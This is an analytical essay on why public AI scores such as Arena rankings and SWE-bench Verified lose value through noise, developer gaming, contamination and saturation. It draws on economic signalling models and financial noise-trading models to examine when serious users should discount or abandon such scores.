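# When public AI scores become too noisy for serious users: leaderboards, noise trading and the cost of private evaluation

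## What public AI scores are for and how they can lose their value

A public AI score is a number, grade or rank that anyone can look up and that many people use to judge the same AI system. Testing a system well takes time and money, and a published score saves each user from repeating the work. For example, a company that wants a language model, an AI system that reads and writes text, to answer its customers' emails might check the text ranking that Arena (2026), a website where the public votes on AI answers, posted on 22 November. The ranking covers 427 models and 9,241,799 votes. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 1,527 points, seven ahead of Gemini 4 Argon. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has 1,502 points at a median cost of 46 cents per task, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash has 1,498 points at about 1 cent. The company may want to pay for Claude Fable 5.1 if the four-point difference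 means better emails, but otherwise it would be spending tens of times more than it needs to.

Arena's table is an *arena leaderboard*, a ranking built from many users' votes between pairs of anonymous model answers. The buyer could also look at a *static benchmark*, a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. A well-known example is SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in August 2024 and which consists of 500 real software problems from open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of each problem and the code before it was fixed, writes its own fix, and passes only if the fixed code passes tests that the model never sees. The last kind of public signal is a *safety indicator*, a public score for how safely a system behaves or how carefully its developer manages risk. Examples include the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and a letter grade for a company's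 precautions. Arena now lists an "Alignment Index" beside its rankings for text, web development and video.

Buyers and sellers use public AI scores for different purposes. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, point out that AI providers watch human ratings for signs that a new release has got worse. Reiter, in *Even good leaderboards may not be useful, because they are gamed*, argues that by 2025 a high position was worth money to vendors, especially from investors. Most of the problems with public scores arise because sellers profit from the same scores that buyers use for guidance.

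### How an arena turns votes into ratings

A visitor to an arena types a request and sees two answers side by side, without the names of the models. The visitor picks the better answer, calls a tie or marks both as bad, and only then does the site reveal the names. The research group LMSYS launched the site in May 2023 as Chatbot Arena, and its launch post, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), borrowed the Elo system that chess players use. Each model has a rating, R, and the difference between two ratings predicts how often one model beats the other:

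P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

A model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of the votes between them, and one with a 400-point lead wins about 91%. Gemini 4 Carbon leads the runner-up by seven points, so it wins about 51%. The 46-cent and 1-cent models are four points apart, so the higher-scoring one wins just over 50.5%.

Under the original Elo method, the site adjusted both models' ratings after every vote, in proportion to how far the result was from the prediction. With a step size of 4, a model that led by 100 points gained about 1.4 points for a win and dropped about 2.6 for a loss. Recent votes counted for more, which suits chess players, whose strength changes, better than it suits AI models that stay the same. The site now uses the Bradley-Terry model, according to Arena's *FAQ*. This method uses the same formula to predict wins, but treats each model's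 strength as fixed and finds the set of ratings that best fits all the votes together, so the order of the votes no longer matters. Arena then multiplies the results by 400 and adds 1,000 so that they resemble chess ratings, a step it calls purely cosmetic.

A figure like 1,527 therefore has meaning only in comparison with other models' ratings. This has turned out to be a strength, because the comparisons held steady as voters became harder to please. Chen and colleagues studied 1.26 million votes from the period between May 2023 and August 2024. The voters didn't know which models they were comparing, and each model stayed the same throughout. Among fourteen pairs that met often in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, but the stronger model of a pair still won the same share of the decisive votes in 2024. The drawback is that a buyer cannot tell from a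 rating whether even the leading model is good enough for the job.

### Informativeness and how a score loses it

*Informativeness* is how much a signal reduces uncertainty about the quality that the user cares about. *Noise* is variation in the signal that has nothing to do with that quality. If a score is simply quality plus independent noise, informativeness is the share of the variance in scores that quality explains:

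informativeness = variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

Suppose true quality has a standard deviation of 50 points across a whole leaderboard, and noise has a standard deviation of 5. Quality then explains 99% of the variance in scores. Among a few leaders whose true quality has a standard deviation of only 5 points, the same noise means quality explains only 50%. So a ranking that is excellent for telling good models from bad ones can still be poor for choosing among the top five, which is what many buyers want it for.

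The answer also depends on which quality the user has in mind. Arena's text ranking is about everyday chat. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly digest of the rankings by the Chinese technology site IT之家, shows that in Arena's ranking for building web pages, Claude Fable 5.2 came first and Gemini 4 Carbon fourth in the same week. In the text ranking, Claude Fable 5.2 was seventh and Gemini 4 Carbon was first.

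Public scores lose informativeness in at least four ways.

*Random noise* comes from having too few votes or test items. In mid-November 2026 Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, ranked 24th in Arena's text ranking. A week later it was 29th, and the week after that, IT之家 reported, it was 27th. Its rating hardly moved, going from 1,485 to 1,482 to 1,483. Arena publishes the uncertainty in its rankings. When the model was 24th, it had 3,995 votes, a margin of error of ±10 points and a "rank spread" of 9 to 50. To get the best rank in that spread, Arena puts the model's rating at the top of its margin and every other model's at the bottom; for the worst rank it does the reverse. Models whose spreads overlap count as tied, and by that rule the top two models on 22 November were also tied. More data reduces the noise, but slowly, because halving a margin of error takes about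 four times as many votes.

*Gaming* means raising a score without equally improving the quality it is meant to measure. A developer might enter twenty variants of a model and publish only the best result, which will be partly due to luck. Arena lets companies test unreleased variants under codenames, and adds a variant's score to the public ranking if the company chooses to release it and it meets Arena's rules. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), an audit of Chatbot Arena that a later section examines, looked at how far large developers had exploited this. Rules about who may submit what, and how much of it they must disclose, help more than collecting extra votes, which only measures the wrong thing more precisely.

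*Contamination* is the presence of test items, or close variants of them, in a model's training data. It can happen without bad intent. SWE-bench Verified, for example, draws on public code that many developers train on anyway. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes tests for leaked knowledge in the company's own GPT-5.2 and in models from Anthropic and Google. For some tasks, each model could reproduce the original human repair or exact details of the problem text. Google's model could do this when given only a task's ID number. The remedy is to use new items or keep the items secret.

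*Saturation* occurs when the best systems score so high that a benchmark no longer separates them, as when two models answer 98 and 99 of 100 questions correctly. This now happens quickly. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes new benchmarks appearing and falling "with clockwork regularity". The highest score a model can realistically reach may also be well below 100%. OpenAI had engineers review 138 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, the ones that an earlier model often failed, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. Many of the tasks' tests rejected correct repairs. The flawed tasks made up 16% of the benchmark, so a model with no leaked knowledge would have struggled to get much beyond 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. A saturated benchmark needs harder questions, and this one also needed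 its flawed tasks repaired.

These faults occur together in the same benchmark. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and in one of them its written reasoning drew on release notes from a later version of the software. A higher score near the ceiling could therefore reflect more exposure to the answers rather than more skill, which is what OpenAI concluded about the benchmark as a whole. The remedies can also conflict. Publishing every test item lets outsiders find broken ones, as OpenAI's reviewers did, but the next model will then train on the published items.

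### Goodhart's law

People usually explain gaming with Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who was writing about monetary policy. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives his original version, which is that a pattern found in statistics "will tend to collapse" when people start using it to control something. The popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), which discusses the inspection of British universities.

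Goodhart's original version of the law is more careful than Strathern's, and more useful here. Steele (1999) explains in *What is Goodhart's Law?* that it concerns regularities that are genuine but depend on the institutions in force when someone collected the data. Before anyone trained models to do well on a given coding test, models that did well on it really were better at coding. That link held partly because nobody was trying to exploit it. Goodhart predicted that such a link will *tend* to collapse, which leaves open how far and how fast, whereas Strathern's version makes the collapse sound sudden and complete.

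Scores can also go wrong in ways that neither version covers. A ranking with too few votes is noisy even if no developer cares about it, and a model can accidentally learn test answers from public code.

### Who takes part and who relies on the result

*Attention-driven participation* may also make public scores less reliable. This is voting, submitting or trading that people do because of publicity or excitement and not because they know anything about quality. Arenas are open to it by design. Anyone may vote on Arena as often as they like, and the site presents its mix of enthusiasts, students, researchers and everyday users as a virtue. Outsiders also find it hard to check who is voting. The vote data behind *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) do not identify voters, and one person may account for many of the votes. However, blind voting makes it hard to favour a brand,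 and an excited voter may still be a good judge of an answer. How much noise such voters add is an empirical question.

A *serious user* is someone who faces real consequences if the signal misleads them, such as the buyer above, a researcher, a developer or a regulator. When the signal gets worse, such a user can discount it or abandon it, and people often confuse the two. *Discounting* means still using the signal but giving it less weight, while *abandonment* means no longer consulting it for decisions.

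In a simple case the right discount follows from the definition of informativeness. If quality and noise both follow bell curves, the best estimate of a model's quality is

average quality + informativeness × (score − average score)

If a score has an informativeness of 0.5, a user who sees a model 40 points above average should expect it to be 20 points better than average. Users should give the score no weight only if it carries no information. Noise alone is therefore a reason to discount a free score, but hardly ever to ignore it. Ignoring it usually requires another reason, such as the effort of interpreting the score, uncertainty about how large its distortions are, or a better source that makes it redundant.

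OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified in this sense when it stopped reporting the scores and urged other developers to stop too. But it recommended another public test, SWE-bench Pro, as the replacement. Giving up on public signals in general is a much larger step, and it usually leads to *private evaluation*, in which the testers withhold the items, the results or both from the public, or to *bilateral evaluation*, in which a developer and one outside party agree on the terms.

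### The comparison with market prices

Financial economists have studied a similar problem for decades. Traders who learn that a company is worth more than its share price buy, which pushes the price up, and traders with bad news sell, which pushes it down. The price thus comes to reflect knowledge that no single trader holds in full. People who trade on such knowledge are *informed traders*. *Noise traders* make trades unrelated to the asset's value, often because they treat noise as if it were information, a definition that *Noise Trader* (2015) takes from Fischer Black. Their orders move the price too, so it only imperfectly reflects what informed traders know (*Listening to the Noise in Financial Markets*, 2023). Still, Black argued in *Noise* (1986) that noise makes trading possible, and with it the prices that everyone else observes. One reason, given by Black and Stone in *Futures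 Markets and Public Policy* (1982), is that informed traders profit at the expense of noise traders, which makes information worth buying. In an AI arena, votes take the place of orders and ratings take the place of prices, but voters earn nothing for spotting an underrated model. Traders can leave the public venue for *off-exchange trading*, inside firms or in private venues that do not display orders, much as an AI buyer can turn to private tests.

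The fear that public AI scores are failing the people who most need them combines two claims. The first is that the scores become less informative as developers game them and attention-driven participation grows. The second is that serious users leave as a result. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a buyer may stay with a poor ranking if every alternative costs more, and a buyer who needs a model for tax law may leave an accurate ranking because it measures everyday chat.

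## What signalling models say about gamed scores

Economists have well-developed signalling models of how gaming makes a score less informative. In these models, people can spend money or effort to look better than they are, and observers know this and adjust. The models can also help serious users decide whether to stop using a public score, because users can calculate how much weight a gamed score deserves and when that weight is too small to bother with.

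### How gaming muddles a score

The economists Frankel and Kartik (2021), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, had in mind cases such as websites that tune their pages for search engines, sellers who buy fake reviews and students who cram for admission tests. Their model carries over easily to AI developers and public scores. It has four parts:

- η (eta) is the true quality of a developer's system, and also the score the system would get if the developer did nothing to inflate it.
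- γ (gamma) is the developer's gaming ability: the skill, money or willingness it has for raising the score without improving the system.
- β (beta) is how strongly users respond to the score. If the score rises by one point, the developer's reward in customers, funding or prestige rises by β points.
- m is how easy this kind of score is to manipulate.

Suppose a developer pushes its score b points above η. It gains βb in reward. Frankel and Kartik assume that the push costs b²/(2mγ), so each extra point costs more than the one before. The developer stops when one more point would cost as much as it brings in, which happens at b = mβγ. The published score is therefore

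x = η + mβγ

Users see x but not its two parts. A score of 80 might come from a system worth 80 whose developer did no gaming, or from a system worth 70 whose developer is good at it. If quality and gaming ability are uncorrelated, then

informativeness = σ²η / (σ²η + m²β²σ²γ)

where σ²η and σ²γ are the variances of quality and gaming ability across developers. Gaming acts as noise, and the noise grows with the square of β. The more people rely on the score, the less it deserves their reliance.

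Gaming makes comparisons between systems less reliable when developers differ in how good they are at it. If all developers were equally good at it, σ²γ would be zero, every score would rise by the same amount, and comparisons would be as reliable as before. Evidence that gaming is widespread is therefore not enough to show that a ranking has become uninformative; one also needs to know how unequal the gaming is.

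### Why it helps to respond less

Let quality and gaming ability both have a variance of 1, and let m = 1. Users who have never seen gaming take scores at face value and set β = 1. Developers start gaming, and informativeness falls to 0.5. In the new data, a one-point lead in score goes with only half a point of extra quality on average, so users cut β to 0.5. Developers then game less, which raises informativeness to 0.8, so users increase β again. The swings get smaller until β settles at 0.68. Frankel and Kartik call this the *fixed point*, where users respond exactly as strongly as the resulting data justify. Informativeness there is also 0.68, because with uncorrelated traits the best weight to put on a score equals its informativeness.

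The main result is that users would do better if they could commit to responding less to the score than they do at the fixed point. The most accurate choice here is β = 0.59, which raises informativeness to 0.74. At the fixed point users are weighting the data as well as possible, so a small cut in β loses almost no accuracy, but it noticeably reduces gaming and so makes the score more informative. The commitment is hard to keep because, once developers have cut back on gaming, the best weight on the data is 0.74, and users will be tempted to raise β to that level.

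The table gives the same calculation for a score that is easier to manipulate. The last column is the average squared error in users' estimates of quality, which is 1 for a user who has no score.

| How users respond | m | β | Informativeness | Error left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At face value | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Fixed point | 1 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Committed to respond less | 1 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
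| At face value | 3 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 9.00 |
| Fixed point | 3 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Committed to respond less | 3 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.56 |

Discounting the score at all provides most of the benefit. When m = 3, people who take the score at face value have nine times the error of people who ignore it. Moving from the fixed point to the committed optimum adds much less, although Frankel and Kartik show that this gain can be large when the strongest gamers tend to have the worst products.

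Users may also never reach the fixed point. Suppose that m = 3 and that each year users set β to the value last year's data would have justified. β then ends up alternating between about 0.87, when informativeness is 0.13, and about 0.13, when informativeness is 0.87, so users trust the score most in the years when it is least informative. An observer in a low-trust year might conclude that users had almost entirely abandoned the score for good, when they were about to start relying on it again.

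Few users of AI scores can commit to underusing them. Google can, because websites tune their pages specifically for its algorithm. A company that buys one AI model has almost no effect on how developers behave, so it does best to give the score the weight its current accuracy justifies. Frankel and Kartik make this point about banks and credit scores: a bank that deliberately underused them would lose out to its competitors. A market of many small users therefore ends up at the fixed point, even though all of them would prefer the committed optimum. Frankel and Kartik also discuss work by Ian Ball in which the publisher of the score does the discounting instead. A leaderboard operator could do this by giving less weight to the components that are easiest to game.

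### When a crowd sets the stakes

The β that developers respond to combines the reactions of everyone who rewards them, including investors, journalists and casual fans. If this crowd keeps β at 1 whatever serious users do, informativeness is 0.50 for m = 1 and 0.10 for m = 3, compared with 0.68 and 0.40 at the fixed point. Serious users can still protect their own decisions by giving the score less weight, but the score itself improves only if the people who determine developers' rewards do the same.

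Serious users have limited influence even when they are a large minority. Again with m = 3, if they provide half of the developers' reward and the crowd provides the other half at full strength, informativeness is about 0.23 when serious users give the score exactly the weight it deserves. Informativeness rises to 0.31 if they ignore the score completely, still below the 0.40 reached when everyone discounts it. Nothing in this model offsets the effect of a careless crowd, whereas in Albert Kyle's model of financial markets, extra noise leads informed traders to trade more.

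*Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* (2025) reaches a compatible result by simulating groups that train a shared AI model without pooling their data. Cutting the weight on fully public metrics from 1.0 to 0.2 shrank the gap between the metric and the real benefit from about 0.06 to about 0.01. A single buyer cannot make this change, because it applies to the whole system.

These calculations depend heavily on whether good developers are also good at gaming. With m = 3 and β = 1, informativeness is 0.10 if the two traits are uncorrelated. Informativeness rises to 0.48 if their correlation is 0.5, perhaps because the richest laboratories are ahead in both, and falls close to zero if the correlation is −0.3 because weaker developers try harder to look good. An audit that measures only the average amount of gaming would miss this correlation.

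### Why a larger audience can make a score worse

Publishing a score to more people raises the stakes for whoever produces it. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) shows that letting more observers see people's actions can therefore leave the existing observers worse informed. This can happen even when the new observers are careful, as long as they matter to whoever produces the score.

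The linear model can illustrate the size of the effect, because m can also stand for how much is at stake. Suppose a benchmark has one group of readers, who respond as at the fixed point with m = 1. If publication adds a second group of the same size, doubling the stakes, m becomes 2. Informativeness then falls from 0.68 to 0.50, even if both groups discount the scores correctly. A third such group would lower it to 0.40.

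The original readers lose, but the public as a whole may still gain. The second group previously had no information and now has a score with an informativeness of 0.50, so the total across both groups rises from 0.68 to 1.00. A serious user can therefore have good reason to wish a benchmark had stayed obscure, even when publishing it was the right decision overall. Reiter observed this kind of rise in stakes, noting that by 2025 a high leaderboard position had become worth money to vendors.

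### When a user should drop the score

A free score is still worth reading in the worst case above, where m = 3 and the crowd keeps β at 1. Gaming adds noise with a variance of 9 there. A user who knows this can estimate each model's quality by multiplying its lead over the average by 0.1, which reduces the variance of the user's uncertainty about quality from 1 to 0.9.

A private test changes the calculation. If all the uncertainties follow bell curves, independent sources combine by adding their precisions, where precision is 1 divided by variance. Suppose that the user's own test has an error variance of 0.25, and so a precision of 4. The precision of what the user knew beforehand is 1, and that of the public score is 1/9. The remaining variance is

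- without the public score: 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.20
- with the public score: 1 / (1 + 4 + 1/9) ≈ 0.196

Before a company had its own test, the public score removed 0.1 of variance; now that it has one, the score removes about 0.00435. If each unit of variance costs the company $100,000 in bad decisions, the value of reading the score properly has fallen from $10,000 to about $435. If working out what the score means costs $1,000 in staff time, the company should have used the score before and should drop it now, even though the score itself hasn't changed. So when users with good private tests abandon a public score, that is weak evidence that the score has deteriorated, and even weaker evidence about what users without such tests should do.

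A user who doesn't know how distorted a score is has another reason to ignore it. In this model, giving a score more than twice its proper weight is worse than ignoring it. Suppose a buyer believes that m is 1 and gives the score a weight of 0.5, but m is really 3 and the right weight is 0.1. The buyer's error is 2.5, compared with 1 for someone who ignores the score. But a buyer who thinks the two values of m are equally likely should still use the score, with a weight of about 0.17, which gives an expected error of 0.83. Ignoring a free score makes sense mainly for people who can't estimate even roughly how likely different levels of distortion are, or who know they won't be able to discount a prominent number once they've seen it.

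In this model, users would not all abandon a score permanently. If nobody responded to it, β would be zero and developers would have no reason to game it. The score would then measure quality perfectly, and somebody would start using it again. Frankel and Kartik prove that β = 0 is never a fixed point. Serious users can stay away permanently only if something else keeps the score bad, such as a crowd that never discounts it for gaming.

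### Benchmarks that wear out

A benchmark can also lose its value when nobody games it, and discounting does nothing to prevent that. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, model this as depreciation, like the wear on a machine. They write a benchmark score as

score = quality + bias + noise / B

where B is the benchmark's validity. Each test item adds to B according to how well it separates the leading models. An item adds most when its difficulty matches the ability of the best current models, and less when it is too easy or too hard. Its contribution also shrinks as developers or their models become familiar with it, through contamination or deliberate practice.

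Their first proposition is that scores become less precise as B falls. This is close to true by definition, since B is defined as what keeps noise down. The variance of the noise is inversely proportional to B squared, so halving B quadruples the variance. The second proposition is that as models improve, more of the useful signal comes from the hardest items. Suppose an item's contribution follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one unit of difficulty, and every item starts at the level of the best models. Once those models have advanced by two units, the benchmark has lost about 86% of its validity, and the variance of the noise is about 55 times what it was.

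The other two propositions concern the supply of replacements. Esposito and Zhang assume that harder items need scarcer experts to write them, so costs rise faster and faster as difficulty increases. Keeping a benchmark valid therefore gets more expensive as AI improves (proposition 3). Benchmark producers will also invest too little, because most of the benefit goes to other people (proposition 4). A producer that captures a fifth of the benefit will stop spending when another dollar would still bring the public five dollars of value.

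The evidence for the cost assumption is indirect. It comes from micro1, a company that recruits professionals to train and evaluate AI systems, and covers more than 1,000 lawyers, doctors, engineers and finance specialists. They earned on average 15–25% more per hour than in their main jobs, and the premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest quarter. That fits the idea that difficult evaluation work is scarce. But the data cover pay for such tasks in general, not the cost of writing benchmark questions that still challenge the best models, and they come from a firm that sells expert labour. If AI systems can help write and check hard questions, costs may rise much less steeply than Esposito and Zhang assume.

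### Why developers tolerate contamination

Frankel and Kartik take differences in gaming ability as given. Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025), in *GAPERON*, a report on a family of French-English language models built at the research institute Inria, ask why developers would let test questions into their training data in the first place. They treat it as a game in which each developer picks a contamination level c between 0 and 1. In slightly different notation from theirs, a developer's payoff is

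g(c − c̄) − ac − D·p(c) − F

The first term is the advantage from having a more contaminated model than the other developers, whose average contamination is c̄. The second is the harm to the model's general abilities. The third is the chance p(c) of getting caught multiplied by the penalty D. F is a fixed cost that applies only if c is above zero.

The other developers' choices change a developer's payoff but not its best choice, because c̄ enters the payoff as a constant that c does not affect. If g is no larger than a, nobody contaminates. If g is larger, the best positive level of contamination is where a little more would raise the expected penalty and the net benefit by the same amount, and developers choose that level if the gain is at least F.

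If g = 1, a = 0.4, D = 1, F = 0.05 and p(c) = c², every developer chooses c = 0.3. Since all do so, nobody gains an advantage, and each is 0.26 worse off than if all had abstained. Doubling the penalty to D = 2 cuts the best positive level to 0.15, where the gain of 0.045 no longer covers the fixed cost F, so everyone abstains. A moderate improvement in detection can therefore have a large effect, at least when developers are close to indifferent.

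The game explains why contamination might be common, but not why rankings would become uninformative. All developers in it are alike and choose the same level of contamination, so if contamination helps all their models equally, the differences between scores remain just as meaningful. Explaining uninformative rankings also requires the unequal gaming abilities in Frankel and Kartik's model.

Godey and colleagues offer some evidence on how much contamination differs between models. They searched the training data of OLMo-2, an open model, for questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, and found exact matches for 24% of them, up from 1% in the data for the previous OLMo. Ten models, including three of the team's own, all did better on the matched questions than on the rest, by between 3.8 and 8.5 percentage points. The team notes that this may be partly because the matched questions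 are easier. Any such effect that is the same for all ten models doesn't change their ranking. The gaps differ between models by at most 4.7 points on about a quarter of the test, so they could change relative scores by only about one point, enough to reorder close rivals but not to make a weak model look strong. However, the search covered only one model's training data, and other models may have seen other questions.

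Automatic filters that select good training text from the web make accidental contamination more likely because they tend to favour exam-style questions with worked answers. Godey and colleagues estimate that keeping only the top 5% of documents ranked by one of these filters makes leaked questions about 20 times as common in the training data. They chose not to remove test questions from their own data because they would be comparing their models with others whose developers had not removed such questions thoroughly.

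### When cleaning up a score increases gaming

Whether making a score harder to game reduces gaming depends on how the score turns into a reward, according to *Paying for Quality vs. Paying for Rank* (Gans and Kominers, 2026). Where scores set prices, such as wages or loan terms, a partial clean-up can increase gaming if most of the variation in the score was gameable to begin with. This is because people trust the cleaner score more, which outweighs the reduced opportunity to game. Where scores determine who gets a fixed number of places by rank, a clean-up always reduces average gaming.

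In a simplified model, a score equals quality plus an *exposure* times a gameable part, where quality and the gameable part each have a variance of 1. Cleaning up the score means lowering the exposure. If scores set prices, the reward for gaming is the exposure multiplied by the trust people place in the score. If scores set ranks, the reward doesn't depend on trust, but on how far a bit of gaming moves a developer's score relative to the overall spread of scores.

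| Exposure | Trust in the score | Reward for gaming, prices | Reward for gaming, ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| 2.0 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.89 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.45 |

In the price column, the reward for gaming rises until the gameable part accounts for only half of the variation in the score, at an exposure of 1.0, and then falls. Trust, which here equals informativeness, rises all the way down the table. The score can therefore become more informative while developers work harder to game it, so more gaming after a reform doesn't prove that the reform failed.

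AI scores can work like both ranks and prices. First place on a leaderboard works like a rank because it is a single position that brings publicity. A customer who pays more for a model because it scores 20 points higher is treating the score as a price. A reform that reduces competition for first place might therefore still increase gaming among lower-ranked developers who compete on price and performance.

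### An exam that became more informative

In a natural experiment in Brazil, higher stakes made a score more informative about quality, the opposite of what all the calculations with Frankel and Kartik's formula imply. *Stakes and Signals* (Reyes, Riehl and Xu, 2024) studies the ENEM, a national exam that the government used for measuring how well high schools were doing. Between 2009 and 2017, Brazil's federal universities, which include the country's most selective, gradually replaced their own entrance exams with it. They switched in different years in different states, and about 81% of their students came from the state where they studied, so in any given year similar students were taking the same exam with much more at stake in some states than in others.

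The researchers studied about 2.5 million final-year students at schools where many students took the exam regardless of its use in admissions. They compared changes in scores between states where universities adopted the exam and states where universities had not yet done so. When the stakes rose, the gap between private-school and public-school students grew by 0.11 standard deviations, or about 9% of the original gap, because private-school students' scores rose while public-school students' scores hardly changed. For private schools with a curriculum designed around entrance exams, the gap with public schools grew by 0.18 standard deviations. This pattern is consistent with gaming by students who had better access to test preparation.

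Yet scores also became better predictors of how students did at university. Their correlation with staying enrolled for three years rose by 23%, and with finishing a degree within five years by 62%, from a low starting point. The pattern held among students on the same degree programmes, so it did not arise only because high scorers got into better universities. The findings on wages were inconclusive because the wage data covered only about a quarter of the students, and only their early careers.

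The result casts doubt on the assumption that users care only about η, not gaming ability. Preparing for an exam takes persistence and teaches people things, and both are useful at university. Reyes and colleagues found that private-school students improved across a wide range of skills, and tended to improve most in the skills that better predicted university results. A correlation between η and γ would not by itself explain this, because in Frankel and Kartik's model a score with no stakes already measures η perfectly, so raising the stakes can only make it a worse measure.

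Frankel and Kartik anticipated the problem and worked out a version in which users value both traits. Suppose users want to predict an equal mix of η and γ, each with a variance of 1. With no stakes, the score reflects only η and has an informativeness of 0.5. When mβ = 1, the score is η + γ and its informativeness is 1. When mβ = 3, gaming ability gets too much weight and informativeness falls to 0.8. So higher stakes can improve a score up to a point and then damage it. Frankel and Kartik also show that the advice to respond less than at the fixed point reverses once gaming ability makes up enough of what users want. For m = 1, this happens when its weight exceeds about 0.38.

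The reform in the Brazilian study mostly changed which exam students crammed for, since many would otherwise have crammed for the universities' own exams. The study therefore didn't compare preparation with no preparation. Some students may also have made little effort when the exam didn't affect them, which would have made the low-stakes scores noisier. Any improvement that came from students trying harder probably wouldn't carry over to AI benchmarks.

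For AI, the question is whether the work developers do to raise a score also makes their systems more useful. Training a model on thousands of new programming exercises to do well on a coding benchmark may well make it better at programming. Training on the benchmark's own answers is less promising, but even there Godey and colleagues found mixed evidence. When they deliberately trained versions of their models on test sets, scores improved even on some benchmarks left out of that training, while the quality of the models' writing got moderately worse. Reyes and colleagues could tell useful preparation from empty preparation by comparing exam scores with graduation records. Doing the same for an AI benchmark would require records of how well models performed in real work before and after developers began to compete on it.

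## What trading models say about noise

In financial markets, the more people trade without useful information, the more money informed traders can make by trading against them. Noise therefore attracts people who can correct it, a mechanism missing from Frankel and Kartik's model of scores. How well it works depends on how many people can become informed, how long they can wait and how much risk they will bear.

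### Why more noise can leave a price just as informative

*Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) gives the standard account, in which three kinds of people trade one asset. An insider knows exactly what the asset will be worth. Noise traders buy and sell at random. A market maker, a dealer who takes the other side of everyone's orders, sees only the total and can't tell whose orders are whose. The market maker sets the price at the best estimate of the asset's value given that total. Noise traders help hide what the insider knows, because if the insider traded alone, an order to buy would immediately reveal that the asset was underpriced.

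Let v be the true value of the asset. Before trading, everyone but the insider believes v has mean p₀ and variance Σ₀. The noise traders' net order has a standard deviation of σᵤ. The market maker raises the price by λ, the *price impact*, for each extra share in the total order.

An insider who buys x shares expects to pay p₀ + λx for each, which gives an expected profit of (v − p₀ − λx)x. This is largest when x = (v − p₀) / (2λ). At that point the insider's own buying has pushed the expected price halfway from p₀ to v, and buying more would raise the cost of every share by too much. The market maker knows that the insider trades this way and chooses λ so that the price is right on average for any given total. Only one value of λ satisfies both conditions:

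- price impact: λ = √Σ0 / (2σu)
- insider's average profit: σu√Σ0 / 2
- variance that remains once people have seen the price: Σ0 / 2

The last expression doesn't contain σu. However much noise there is, the price explains half the variance in the asset's value.

Suppose people expect the asset to be worth 100, Σ0 = 4 and the insider knows the true value is 102. With σu = 1, the insider buys one share at an expected price of 101 and makes 1. With σu = 3, each share moves the price only a third as far, so the insider buys three shares, still at an expected price of 101, and makes 3. The last row of the table shows what would happen if noise tripled and the insider didn't react.

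| Noise, σu | Shares the insider buys | Price impact | Insider's average profit | Variance remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1/3 | 3 | 2 |
| 3, no reaction | 1 | 1/5 | 1.8 | 3.6 |

If the insider did not react, the price would explain only 10% of the variance. The insider's profit motive keeps it at 50%. The market maker breaks even on average, so the insider's profit comes entirely from the noise traders' losses.

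Kyle also lets trading continue over many rounds. The insider's trades then reveal the information gradually, and by the end the price reflects all of it. Doubling the noise still has no effect on prices and doubles the insider's profit.

Some evidence suggests that real traders divide roughly this way. *Price Formation in Field Prediction Markets* (2022) applies a method derived from Kyle's model to a *prediction market*, in which people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts. The method identifies traders whose orders added significant information to the price. Together, the remaining traders moved the price much as noise traders would.

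Kyle's result depends on the insider being indifferent to risk, and he notes that it doesn't hold otherwise. Larger orders are riskier because the noise traders make the final price unpredictable. If the insider has exponential utility, as economists commonly assume, with a risk aversion of 1, the price in this example explains 34% of the variance when σu is 1 but only 22% when σu is 3.

### Why a market needs some noise

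Kyle's insider gets information for free. In *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), Grossman and Stiglitz asked who would pay for it. In their model, part of an asset's return is unpredictable, and anyone can pay c to learn the other part. People who don't pay can still watch the price, which tends to rise when those who paid have good news. Random changes in the asset's supply provide the noise.

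Without noise, the price would reveal everything learned by the traders who paid for information. Each of them could then stop paying and do just as well by watching the price. But if nobody paid, the price would reveal nothing, and anyone who bought the information would profit if it was cheap enough, so there is no stable outcome. Noise makes one possible by hiding enough of what the paying traders know for them to earn back the cost.

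With noise, people switch to paying until payers and non-payers are equally well off. The price then has an informativeness, measured as the share of variance it explains in the part of the return that people can learn, of

1 − (e^(2ac) − 1) / n

where a is the traders' risk aversion and n is the variance of the learnable part divided by the variance of the unpredictable part. Here too, the amount of noise drops out. Let a = 1, n = 1 and c = 0.091, which gives an informativeness of 0.8, and suppose that there is just enough noise for a fifth of traders to pay. If the standard deviation of the noise triples, three-fifths of traders pay and informativeness stays at 0.8.

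This result depends on more traders being able to become informed. If the share who pay for information stays at a fifth, tripling the noise cuts informativeness from 0.8 to 0.31. Even with free entry, further noise reduces informativeness once everyone has paid. In this example, everyone has paid when noise reaches five times its original level, and at ten times informativeness is down to 0.5.

Even when entry is free, doubling the cost of information, c, lowers informativeness from 0.8 to 0.56, because fewer people find the information worth buying. A noisy market where anyone can get information cheaply may therefore be more accurate than a quiet one where research is expensive.

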